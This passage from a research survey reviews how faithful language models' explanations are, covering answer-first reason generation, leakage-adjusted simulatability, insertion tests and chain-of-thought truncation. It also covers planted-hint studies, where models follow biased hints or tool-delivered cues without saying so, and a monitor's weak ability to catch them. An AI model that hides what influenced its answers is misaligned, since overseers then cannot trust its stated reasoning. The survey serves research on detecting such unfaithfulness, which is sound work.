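Another approach tests the evidence instead of trusting what the model wrote. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Parameswaran, 2026) presents a method that searches for a small part of the input that leads the language model to the same answer as the whole input. It works with any language model and costs about as much as the original query. The method uses the sufficiency test for rationales to find the evidence. Redundancy is a problem here too, because if the input states a fact twice, the test can't show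 which statement the model used for its original answer.

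## A text-to-text model that gives its answer and then its reason

Alignments and citations link an output to parts of its input, but they don't give an argument for the output. A text-to-text model can also write a reason in ordinary sentences. In *WT5?!* (short for "Why, T5?"), Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained Google's encoder-decoder model T5 to do this.

### One extra word in the input

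To get a reason as well as an answer, Narang and colleagues put "explain" at the start of the input and added "explanation:" and a reason to the end of the target, the text that T5 learns to write. Their running example is a film review:

| Training example | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | sentiment: … we both thought the acting was terrible! | negative |
| Answer and reason | explain sentiment: … we both thought the acting was terrible! | negative explanation: the acting was terrible |

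The network, the loss function and the decoding procedure stay the same. Examples with and without reasons can go into one training set, so a dataset with many labels and few reasons is still fully usable. After training, the user adds "explain" to the input whenever they want a reason.

Some datasets contain marked passages instead of written reasons. For these, the target lists the passages one after another, each with its own "explanation:". A program then looks up each generated passage in the input and ignores the few it can't find.

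### The reasons it learned from

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built the largest collection of reasons, *e-SNLI*, by paying crowdworkers to explain the labels of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and is labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. The workers saw the correct label, highlighted the words that mattered and then wrote a reason. In one pair, the premise describes an adult holding a stick, and the hypothesis describes the adult walking away empty-handed. The worker explained the "contradiction" label by writing "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." The error rate in a sample of 1,000 reasons was 9.6 percent.

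A network given only the hypothesis predicted 66 of 100 labels correctly, because certain words are correlated with the label, but it wrote only about 7 correct reasons per 100. A correct reason is therefore much harder to produce by a shortcut than a correct label. A model could still predict the label by a shortcut and use both sentences to write the reason.

CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with written reasons, is much noisier. One question has the answer "cooties" and the reason "american horror comedy film directed". In Movie Reviews and MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, the reasons are passages marked in the text.

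All these reasons explain why a label is right. The workers who wrote them couldn't know how a future network would arrive at the label, so a model trained on them learns to write the kind of reason a person would write.

### Results in 2020

Narang and colleagues got these results with the largest version of T5, which has 11 billion parameters:

| Dataset | Task score | Match with human reasons | Model's reasons accepted | Dataset's reasons accepted |
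|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 92.3 | 33.7 (BLEU) | 90 | 78 |
| CoS-E | 82.7 | 5.2 (BLEU) | 30 | 16 |
| Movie Reviews | 99.0 | 31.5 (F1) | 94 | 99 |
| MultiRC | 86.6 | 76.9 (F1) | 50 | 51 |

The task score is accuracy in percent, except for MultiRC, where it is an F1 score. The F1 in the third column measures the overlap between the model's passages and the marked ones. The last two columns give the percentage of 100 examples for which a majority of five crowdworkers judged that the reason supported the label. When the reasons were passages, the crowdworkers saw them one at a time, so they couldn't notice if an important one was missing.

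The model set accuracy records on e-SNLI and Movie Reviews. The scores for its reasons are harder to interpret. On e-SNLI, its reasons scored 33.7 BLEU, well above the 22.5 that one crowdworker's reason scores when compared with two others'. Narang and colleagues took such results as a sign that the model had learned the quirks of each dataset's explanations, not that it explained better than people. The crowdworkers' ratings measure only how plausible the reasons seem.

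### Training with few annotated reasons

The designers also removed most of the reasons from the training data and kept all the labels. With only 100 reasons, the e-SNLI model still beat the previous record BLEU score of 27.6, and its accuracy hardly changed. On CoS-E, neither accuracy nor BLEU fell.

The model needed more annotated examples to learn to mark passages than to write free-text reasons. On Movie Reviews, which has 1,600 training examples, the overlap score was reasonable with 1,000 of them annotated but close to zero with 100. On MultiRC, it was reasonable with 10,000 annotated examples and zero with fewer. Narang and colleagues suggest that writing many passages takes more supervision than writing one free-text reason. T5 had also seen a great deal of ordinary prose before this training, but probably few lists of copied passages.

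A model could also learn to explain its answers from one dataset and then do so on another. After training on the reasons in e-SNLI, it wrote reasons for MNLI, an inference dataset that has more varied texts but no reasons. Raters accepted 82 percent of the reasons it wrote.

### The answer is fixed first

Because the target puts the answer before the reason, the probability of the whole output splits into two factors:

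p(answer, reason | x) = p(answer | x) · p(reason | x, answer)

Suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 and, once it has written "negative", gives "the acting was terrible" a probability of 0.2. The whole output then has a probability of 0.18. In the main experiments, WT5 chose the most probable token at each step, so it had settled on "negative" before it computed any probability for the reason. The reason therefore can't have produced the answer, and editing or deleting it would change nothing. (A beam search is a partial exception, because it can drop an answer whose reason turns out to be improbable.)

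A reason generated after the answer may still be accurate, because the same network generates both and the decoder can use the same encoder vectors for each. But training only rewards the model for matching human reasons, which it could do without describing its own computation. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that the model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

An earlier answer-first model often gave wrong reasons for correct answers. Camburu and colleagues built it when they released e-SNLI, by adding a decoder for reasons to a recurrent classifier. Its accuracy was 83.96 percent, against 84.01 percent without reasons. It labelled 80 of the first 100 test examples correctly, but only 35 percent of its reasons for those 80 were correct. T5 writes far better reasons, so a mismatch between its answer and its reason would be harder to spot.

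### Pointing to sentences instead of writing them

Models can also contradict themselves. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for hypotheses that would make an e-SNLI model give contradictory explanations. For a premise about a man snowboarding, the model justified one label with "Snowboarding is done outside" and another with "Snowboarding is not done outside". Starting from 9,824 test examples, they found an estimated 443 distinct contradictions with realistic hypotheses. This model wrote its reason before its answer, so the problem isn't limited to models that answer first. A contradiction doesn't show whether the model misreported its reasoning or reasoned badly.

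Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues (2020), in *FiD-Ex*, limited the model's opportunity to invent explanations by having it cite input sentences. They put a marker (S1, S2 and so on) before each sentence of a passage and trained T5 to output the markers. When asked whether Sanskrit is the world's first language, the model might output "False explanation: S2 explanation: S3". A program then replaces the markers with the sentences. For long documents, the encoder processes up to ten chunks separately and the decoder attends to all of them.

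The markers alone made a large difference. These results are for the 220-million-parameter T5 with a single chunk. Overlap is the F1 score between the model's evidence and the evidence that people marked:

| Dataset | Overlap, copied text | Overlap, markers | Accuracy, copied text | Accuracy, markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 46.9 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 72.9 |
| Movie Reviews | 30.0 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 89.0 |
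| Evidence Inference | 14.8 | 29.4 | 64.2 | 63.3 |
| MultiRC | 67.2 | 72.3 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| FEVER | 71.0 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 92.7 |

With 2,000 training examples from MultiRC, the overlap was 65.9, and extra training on other question-answering data raised it to 68.8. WT5 had scored zero with fewer than 10,000 annotated examples. The main reason for these gains may be that writing "S2" is easier than copying a long sentence word for word. It probably isn't that the model invents less text, since WT5 rarely wrote passages that weren't in the input.

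Lakhotia and colleagues say the markers eliminate fabricated reasons, which is a slight overstatement. In 4 percent of the 50 BoolQ outputs they inspected, all chosen because the evidence didn't exactly match the human marking, the model named a sentence that didn't exist. A program can easily catch that error, but it can't tell when a real sentence had no influence on the answer. The planted-word experiments showed the same weakness in citations.

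### A separate predictor and explainer

The two factors of the probability can also belong to two networks. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, trained one T5 model to predict the answer and another to write a reason from the input and the answer. They compared this pair with a single joint model of the WT5 kind while varying the share of training examples that had reasons:

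| Data and share with reasons | Joint: accuracy | Separate: accuracy | Joint: BLEU | Separate: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, 10% | 87.65 | 90.81 | 25.91 | 27.83 |
| e-SNLI, 100% | 90.91 | 90.81 | 27.68 | 29.36 |
| CoS-E 1.0, 30% | 61.19 | 65.05 | 5.08 | 6.40 |
| CoS-E 1.0, 100% | 64.11 | 65.05 | 5.35 | 6.51 |

The separate predictor learns from every labelled example, so its accuracy doesn't depend on how many examples have reasons. Jang and Lukasiewicz trained the joint model only on examples that had reasons. WT5 was also trained on the unexplained examples, and its e-SNLI accuracy held steady with 100 reasons. So when reasons are scarce, most of the separate predictor's accuracy advantage probably comes from how Jang and Lukasiewicz trained the joint model. The small advantage in BLEU remains when every example has a reason.

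The explainer can generate a reason for any answer it receives. In one test example, the premise describes someone painting an image of a woman, and the hypothesis describes a woman painting a portrait. The predictor wrongly chose "entailment", and the explainer's reason was "A portrait is an image." Given the correct label, "neutral", the explainer generated "Not all images are a portrait." Jang and Lukasiewicz see this as a way to diagnose errors, since here the explainer could justify the correct label and the predictor made the error. They write that a joint model can't be tested this way, but an analyst could force a different answer into its prefix and let it generate a reason.

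Separating the explainer from the predictor makes faithful explanations harder to achieve. The explainer receives the predictor's answer but none of its hidden states, so it can only justify the answer, with no information about how the predictor reached it. A joint model has access to that information, and several groups have tested whether its reasons are connected to its answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still sorts free-text explainers into predict-then-explain, explain-then-predict and joint designs.

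### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Reasons that give the answer away inflate ordinary simulatability scores. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction. Their observer is another T5 model, which tries to predict the explained model's answer from the input alone, from the reason alone, and from both. A reason counts as leaking if the observer succeeds from the reason alone. The score is

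LAS = ½ (G₁ + G₀)

where G₁ is the gain in the observer's accuracy from adding the reason to the input, averaged over the leaking examples, and G₀ is the same gain over the others.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 reasons leak. On these, the reason raises the observer's accuracy from 80 to 98 percent, a gain of 18 points. On the other 100, it lowers accuracy from 70 to 66 percent, a loss of 4 points. The average gain across all 1,000 reasons is 15.8 points, but LAS weights the two groups equally, so it is only (18 − 4)/2 = 7 points.

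The results, with 95 percent confidence intervals, were:

| Source of the reasons | e-SNLI | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 ± 2.0 | 14.7 ± 3.8 |
| Joint model, reason written for its answer | 4.3 ± 4.1 | −1.3 ± 4.0 |
| Joint model, reason written without its answer | −15.8 ± 1.8 | −7.1 ± 3.6 |

The second row shows the design closest to WT5. On e-SNLI, its reasons helped the observer about as much as human reasons did, and on CoS-E they didn't help measurably. The interval for e-SNLI is wide partly because of the score's formula. Even human reasons leaked the answer about 97 percent of the time there, so if a model's reasons leak as often, the 3 percent of examples whose reasons don't leak it determine half the score.

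Hase and colleagues also had crowdworkers rate the reasons on a five-point scale. The ratings had little relation to LAS and rose most clearly with leakage, so people preferred reasons that gave the answer away. This makes the 90 percent acceptance rate for WT5 less impressive, though its raters answered a simpler yes-or-no question.

Researchers also disagree about what such scores should reward. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) argue in *FRAME* that a "reason" that merely repeats the predicted answer should get the best possible score, because nothing could be more consistent with that answer. Hase and colleagues had designed LAS to give such a reason no special credit. Chan and colleagues also found that existing scores of this family failed at least one of FRAME's three requirements. They attribute this to the observer's pretraining, because the observer can use what it learned there to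 guess the answer without the reason.

On either view, the observer only reads text. A high score means that a reason carries information about the answer, which can be true even of an invented reason. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead has the observer predict answers to related questions, where repeating the original answer is less useful.

### Noise and shared input words

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, looked inside the model for a link between its answer and its reason. They used T5 in the WT5 format and argued that if the same process produces the two, damage to the input should affect both.

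They added random noise to the input vectors in increasing amounts. One test question was what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. At a noise variance of 10, the model still answered "have fun" and explained that "eating a hamburger with friends is fun". At 20, it gave no valid answer, and its reason was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across that version of CoS-E, accuracy fell most steeply between variances of 15 and 20, and the reasons were least useful to an observer at 20. Results on the other datasets were similar.

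In another test, they used gradients to find the input words that mattered most for the answer, masked 10 to 30 percent of the input on that basis, and retrained the model. This made the reasons worse than random masking did. Masking the words that mattered most for the reason likewise made the answers less accurate.

Wiegreffe and colleagues present both properties as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Both may appear even without a link between the answer and the reason. Two unconnected models reading the same noisy sentence would probably fail at similar noise levels, and both would depend on the words "hamburger" and "friends". Running these tests on a separate predictor and explainer, like Jang and Lukasiewicz's, would show how strongly passing them supports a link.

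### Inserting a word that changes the answer

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues looked for individual reasons that must have left out something that affected the answer. They inserted a word or short phrase into the input. If this changes the answer, the new reason should mention the inserted text.

In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answers "neutral". When "blue" is added before "suit", the model sensibly answers "contradiction", but its reason is "A man is not a tall person." This reason is absurd and does not mention the colour.

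The team trained a T5 model to propose insertions and also tried random adjectives and adverbs. For each example, each method tried four words or phrases at each of four positions. These are the combined results for the joint answer-first design. ComVE is a task in which the model picks the one of two sentences that violates common sense:

| Dataset | Answer changed (% of all examples) | Insertion missing from reason (% of changed answers) | Both (% of all examples) |
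|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 64 | 49 | 31 |
| CoS-E | 57 | 86 | 49 |
| ComVE | 58 | 74 | 43 |

The last figure ranged from 31 to 59 percent across the four designs they tested, and no design was consistently best. They searched 800 examples by hand and found no reasons that paraphrased the inserted words.

These percentages don't measure how often the models' reasons are unfaithful. A longer search would find more failures, and the test covers only answers that an insertion changed. An insertion can also act indirectly, by making the model focus on another word that the reason does mention. Some insertions, such as a "semi-formal drummer", are so odd that the model's response may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary inputs.

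### Rebuilding the input from the reason

Atanasova and colleagues also tested whether a reason is sufficient for the answer it supports by turning the reason into a new input and running the model on it. In one e-SNLI example, the premise describes people talking outside a building, and the hypothesis is that they are having a chat before going into their work building. The model answered "neutral" and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The new input therefore had the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat". The model answered "entailment", which contradicts its own reason. The original answer more likely came from the hypothesis's mention of a work building, which is not in the premise.

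For the joint answer-first design, the team could rebuild 45 percent of the e-SNLI inputs. The reasons failed in 7.8 percent of all examples, or about one in six of those rebuilt. On ComVE, where the team replaced the sensible sentence with the reason, 40 percent of the reasons failed.

Rebuilding the input relies on handwritten rules for each dataset, and the team found none that worked for CoS-E. A rebuilt input can also be unlike the training data. In ComVE, for example, a reason such as "Lawyers do not treat people" replaces a sentence about someone visiting a doctor. Some failures may therefore come from the new input rather than the reason. Passing the test is also weak evidence, since a reason can be sufficient for an answer without being the model's actual basis for it.

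### Reasons that mention everything

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) pointed out two flaws in the insertion test in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. A model could pass every time by repeating its whole input as the reason. The test also counts an insertion that moves a probability from 49 to 51 percent, because the answer flips, but does not count one that moves it from 1 to 49 percent.

Their correction measures how far each insertion shifts the probabilities of all the answers:

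TVD = ½ Σ |P(answer) − Q(answer)|

where P is the probability before the insertion and Q the probability after it. If entailment, neutral and contradiction go from 10, 80 and 10 percent to 5, 15 and 80 percent, the changes are 5, 65 and 70 points, and the total variation distance (TVD) is 0.70. They then correlate this distance with whether the reason mentions the inserted word. A model that mentions everything, or mentions words at random, gets no credit.

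The correction changed which dataset looked best. Siegel and colleagues used Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, a decoder-only model, and gave it 20 worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it. These are the results when it answered first:

| Dataset | Insertion test: percent unfaithful | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3 | 0.411 |
| ECQA (commonsense questions) | 24.1 | 0.083 |
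| ComVE | 70.0 | 0.172 |

ECQA scores best on the original test and worst on the corrected one, because its long reasons repeat much of the question whether or not those words affected the answer. The corrected test still checks only whether the reason contains the inserted word, so an illogical reason that contains it counts as a success.

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), Siegel, Heess and colleagues applied tests of this kind to 75 language models from 13 families. Larger and more capable models were consistently more faithful on every measure, so the high failure rates for the small T5 models of 2023 are a poor guide to current systems. The test is still in use. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) describes a version in which a GPT model writes 20 natural-sounding insertions for each example.

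*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) raises the more basic objection that many of these tests measure whether a model's outputs agree with one another, not whether a reason matches the process inside the model. That fairly describes the insertion and rebuilding tests, since neither examines a hidden state. They can still expose a bad reason, as in the chat example, but a model could be perfectly consistent and still reach its answers by a process that its reasons don't describe.

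Designers can also train a model to give faithful explanations rather than imitate human reasons. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used an attribution method to find a word that mattered to the model's answer, then trained the model to give that word as its explanation. This made explanations more faithful on three classification tasks, with signs of improvement on longer explanations and unfamiliar tasks. Because the training targets come from the attribution method, the model would also learn that method's errors.

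## Reasons written before the answer

WT5 settled on its answer before it wrote a reason, so the reason couldn't affect the answer. A language model can also write its reasoning first, as a chain of thought, and then answer. The probability of the whole output then splits the other way round:

p(reason, answer | x) = p(reason | x) · p(answer | x, reason)

When a model writes its reason first, the reason is part of the prefix it uses to choose its answer. Suppose the translation model that wrote "zijn" for "her" had first written a note that the teacher is a woman. The note could have raised the probability of "haar", and an analyst could check this by editing the note and rerunning the translation with it.

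The input x still appears in both factors, so a reason can mislead in two ways. The model may ignore the reason, in which case p(answer | x, reason) stays about the same whatever the reason is. The reason may also omit something that mattered. If a prompt hints that the answer is B, the model may write a good argument for B without mentioning the hint. The argument then leads to the answer, but a reader can't tell why the model argued for B.

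Most of the evidence on both problems comes from decoder-only language models, usually answering multiple-choice questions.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a decoder-only model with 175 billion parameters relied on its written reasoning. The model wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each. The researchers cut each chain after every sentence in turn and had the model answer from the shortened text. If the answer stayed the same however much they cut, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning.

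In another test, a second model inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, and the first model continued from there. In one question, 30 percent of a fictional people own a television, and 24 percent of those own at least four. The first model originally multiplied the two figures and correctly reached 7.2 percent. When the second model changed 24 to 20, the first model calculated 6 percent, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67 percent.

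In the table, the first two columns of numbers are scores from 0 to 1 for how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where the researchers intervened. The last two give accuracy in percent:

| Dataset | Cutting | Adding a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
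| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The full chain of thought changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on the algebra questions, but less than 10 percent of the time on the three science datasets. The model could already answer most of the science questions without reasoning, so its chains of thought for them resemble the reasons WT5 writes after its answer.

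A model can also rely on its reasoning without becoming more accurate. On HellaSwag, reasoning changed some answers and lowered accuracy by nearly five points.

Two further tests checked whether the model used the text in hidden ways. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so extra computing time alone didn't explain the benefit of reasoning. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same, which suggests the model wasn't storing information in the exact wording.

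On most tasks, larger and more capable models relied less on their written reasoning, perhaps because they needed it less. Siegel and colleagues found that larger models give more faithful explanations, but they tested something different: whether an explanation mentions the words that changed an answer.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, object that cutting and corrupting both change the information in the text. If an inserted mistake changes the answer, the model may have followed the argument, or it may just have picked up the wrong number. They therefore keep every step and shuffle the order. With ℓ for the average log-probability per token of the original answer, their score is

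F = ℓ(original order) − average of ℓ(shuffled orders)

If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 after the original reasoning, and 0.5 and 0.3 after two shuffled versions, F is about 0.84. However, a model that relied on every step could still score near zero if the order of the steps hardly matters, as when a chain of thought rules out three options one by one.

### Planted hints

These tests can't reveal an influence that the reasoning leaves out, so other researchers introduce one deliberately. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) biased prompts by, for example, attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the worked examples so that their answers followed a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought didn't mention the bias.

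In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models six kinds of hint and measured how often the chain of thought mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. The rate was 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer. When reinforcement learning made a model use hints more, its chain of thought mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

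Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer. Young then judged in two ways whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. These are the results in percent for the five hints that consisted of text:

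| Hint | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search, then a vote by three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata contains it | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 79.4 | 88.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while the phrase search counted any matching expression, such as "professor believes". This probably explains the 43-point gap for the professor hint. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often without giving the professor's opinion as a reason for their choice.

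By Claude's judgement, the rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses per token explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost double its score in the 2025 experiment. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was probably more generous, and the model may have changed in the meantime. A percentage from one such experiment is therefore a poor guide to the result of another, although comparisons between models within an experiment are more informative.

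A reader who sees only the final answer learns much less. A keyword search found some acknowledgement in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that a final answer is often just a short statement of the choice. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a companion analysis of 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint, found that 11.8 percent had no acknowledgement in either the reasoning or the final answer.

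### Hints that arrive through tools

An agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) may pick up a hint from an email or a document instead of the user's question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies …* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 15 open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. In one scenario, the model gives its view on a county vote about resettling Afghan refugees, and the context reveals the user's politics. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The text either summarized the user's preference or contained raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

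They measured how often answers followed the preference (the cue-following rate, CFR), and how often the reasoning behind those answers stated a decision to tailor them (the verbalised commitment rate, VCR). The share of answers that followed the preference without saying so is

UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR)

If 50 of 100 answers follow the preference, and the decision is stated in the reasoning for 30 of those 50, then CFR is 0.5, VCR is 0.6 and the unverbalised adoption rate (UAR) is 0.2.

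All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came through a tool, and also when they had to infer it. The gap in VCR between preferences given in the user's message and those given through a tool ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning changed the corresponding gap in UAR by at most 0.07. The researchers kept only cases in which the model had not committed to a side without the cue, which makes it less likely that the model would have taken the same side anyway.

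The omissions also matter for automatic monitoring. Gema and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna to look for answers that followed the preference, with and without access to the reasoning. Access to the reasoning detectably helped only when the preference was in the user's message.

### Whether an omission makes a reason unfaithful

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, list ways a chain of thought can mislead, including unacknowledged shortcuts and answers driven by bias. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a reason can be incomplete without being unfaithful. No short text could describe everything that happens in a large network, so leaving out a hint doesn't show that the rest of the reason is false.

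Their experiments used two small Llama models and Gemma 3 4B. The hint test classified at least 80 percent of the chains of thought as unfaithful. But when the researchers replaced these chains with three dots, the answer changed in up to 60 percent of cases, and in more than 20 percent in many settings. In those cases the model was using the text, even though the text didn't mention the hint.

They also drew many responses to each question. If n responses follow the hint and c of those mention it, the chance that at least one of k responses does so is

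faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one response in ten mentions the hint, a sample of five has a 50 percent chance of including it. With the professor hint, Gemma reached nearly 0.9 at 16 responses, while the Llama models stayed below 0.5. For hints in metadata or in marks beside the answer, extra responses made little difference.

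This is weak evidence that the omissions are merely incompleteness, because the score rises with k even if a model mentions a hint only occasionally, and a user normally reads only one response. The mediation analysis in the same work, which separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the reasoning from the part that bypasses it, is more persuasive. Some of the effect passed through chains of thought that never mentioned the hint. Such a chain includes some of the steps that led to the answer but omits the hint that started them. It may help someone find a faulty step, but it is unreliable for detecting hidden influences.

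METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* suggests treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad for memory and planning, not as a narrative of the model's thinking. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, considers complete faithfulness a very demanding standard that most safety analyses may not need. On this view, chains of thought are most trustworthy when the model can't solve the problem without writing things down. The results for algebra and easy science questions fit this.

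### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers

Researchers can check whether a model uses the steps it writes down by comparing its description with the computation inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added numbers such as 36 and 59. They traced how internal features, which are patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning, contributed to the output.

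To add 36 and 59, the model used some features to estimate the size of the sum and others to work out its last digit, much like entries in a lookup table. One feature described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. A sum somewhere in the nineties with a last digit of 5 must be 95. When someone asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described the column-by-column method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

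That description is plausible but doesn't match the computation. The model probably learned it from texts in which people explain addition, just as WT5 learned to write the reasons people write. The description also came after the answer. If the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" first, the carried digit would have been in the prefix, where the model could have used it to work out the tens. Even then, the model might have got 15 from a lookup feature. A chain of thought can therefore give the intermediate results a model used without describing how it computed each one.

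### Rewarding models for using their reasoning

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards only a correct final answer, so two chains of thought that reach it receive the same reward. Yu and colleagues added a second reward based on their shuffling score. Among correct responses to the same question, those whose answers depended more on the order of the steps received a higher reward.

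Researchers trained Gemma 3 4B on a logic puzzle and a number puzzle, then tested it on five other puzzle datasets. Accuracy was 37.0 percent before training, 41.8 percent with a reward for correct answers alone and 46.8 percent with a reward based on shuffling added. Adding either of two rewards based on truncation lowered it to 34.2 percent. Models trained with existing rewards of this kind wrote less informative reasoning and corrected themselves less. One likely cause is that a model can make its answer more sensitive to truncation by leaving useful information until late in the text.

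With the shuffling reward, the model also acknowledged hints more often, 34.0 percent of the time compared with 20.2 percent for the best alternative. The researchers hadn't trained it to mention hints, so this is some evidence that models that rely more on their written steps also disclose more of what influenced their answers. Even so, the model left out about two-thirds of the hints that had changed its answers.

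### Training on attributions

Another approach is to train a model to report what influenced its answer, as Doi and colleagues did for explanations written after the answer. They say faithful chains of thought would be hard to build as training targets, because every step would have to influence the later steps and the answer.

They gave each input word a leave-one-out score, replacing the word with a redaction mark and measuring the fall in the probability of the predicted label. The word with the highest score became the training target. The models learned to name that word, to redact it themselves, or to replace it so that the label would change. An explanation passed the test if the corresponding edit did change the label. These are the percentages that passed for Tulu 2 13B, a decoder-only model, before and after training on each task and style:

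| Explanation | Sentiment of posts | Inference (SNLI) | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a word | 14.0 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |
| Redacts a word | 11.0 → 20.4 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 14.9 → 26.5 |
| Replaces a word | 30.3 → 59.5 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

Most scores rose, but two fell, and most explanations still failed. One reason is that removing a single word often isn't enough to change a label. The researchers tested 1,000 of their own training targets for naming a word in a post, and only 30.4 percent passed.

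Training a model to name words in the sentiment task also raised its scores by 7.2 points on inference and 4.4 points on news topics. Redacting and replacing words didn't transfer well to new tasks, but a model trained only to name words also got better at redacting and replacing them. On news topics it named words such as "Iraq" and "Google", so it hadn't simply memorised emotional words. Building the data and training the 13-billion-parameter model took about 43 hours of GPU time.

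In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) compared the input words that influenced an answer with those that influenced the explanation after it. Llama 3.1 8B wrote five explanations for each of its answers. The researchers ranked these by how well each explanation's attribution scores correlated with the answer's, and trained the model to prefer the highest-ranked explanation to the lowest.

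On ECQA, with LIME as the attribution method, the average rank correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.21. For the worst of five explanations, it rose from 0.05 to 0.08, which the researchers report as a gain of 57 percent. Accuracy barely changed. Training the model only to imitate the best explanations lowered the average to 0.11, so the contrast with bad examples mattered. The gains carried over to other question sets.

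### Whether attribution is a sound standard

The gains didn't carry over to other attribution methods. Models that learned from LIME scores improved mainly when they were also evaluated with LIME, and the same was true of integrated gradients. Admoni and colleagues conclude that each method captures a different notion of importance.

Their comparison of LIME and integrated gradients suggests a more serious problem. The two methods chose the same best explanation out of five only about 20 percent of the time, no more often than two random rankings would. The researchers call the agreement between the rankings "moderate", but at least one method must be a poor guide to which explanation is most faithful, unless the explanations were too similar for the choice to matter.

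The training targets used by Doi and colleagues are more directly connected to the model's behaviour, because each comes from an actual change to the input. But the test is nearly the same as the procedure that produced the targets, since both involve redacting words. A model could therefore improve by learning which words tend to change a label when removed, without learning anything about how it combines words.

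Comparing attributions also doesn't check what an explanation means. Suppose an answer and its explanation both depend mainly on "sail" and "wind". Their attribution scores could correlate perfectly even if the explanation said that wind stops boats from moving. Attribution can show that an explanation draws on the wrong part of the input, but it can't confirm that the stated argument is the one the model used.

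### Quantised models

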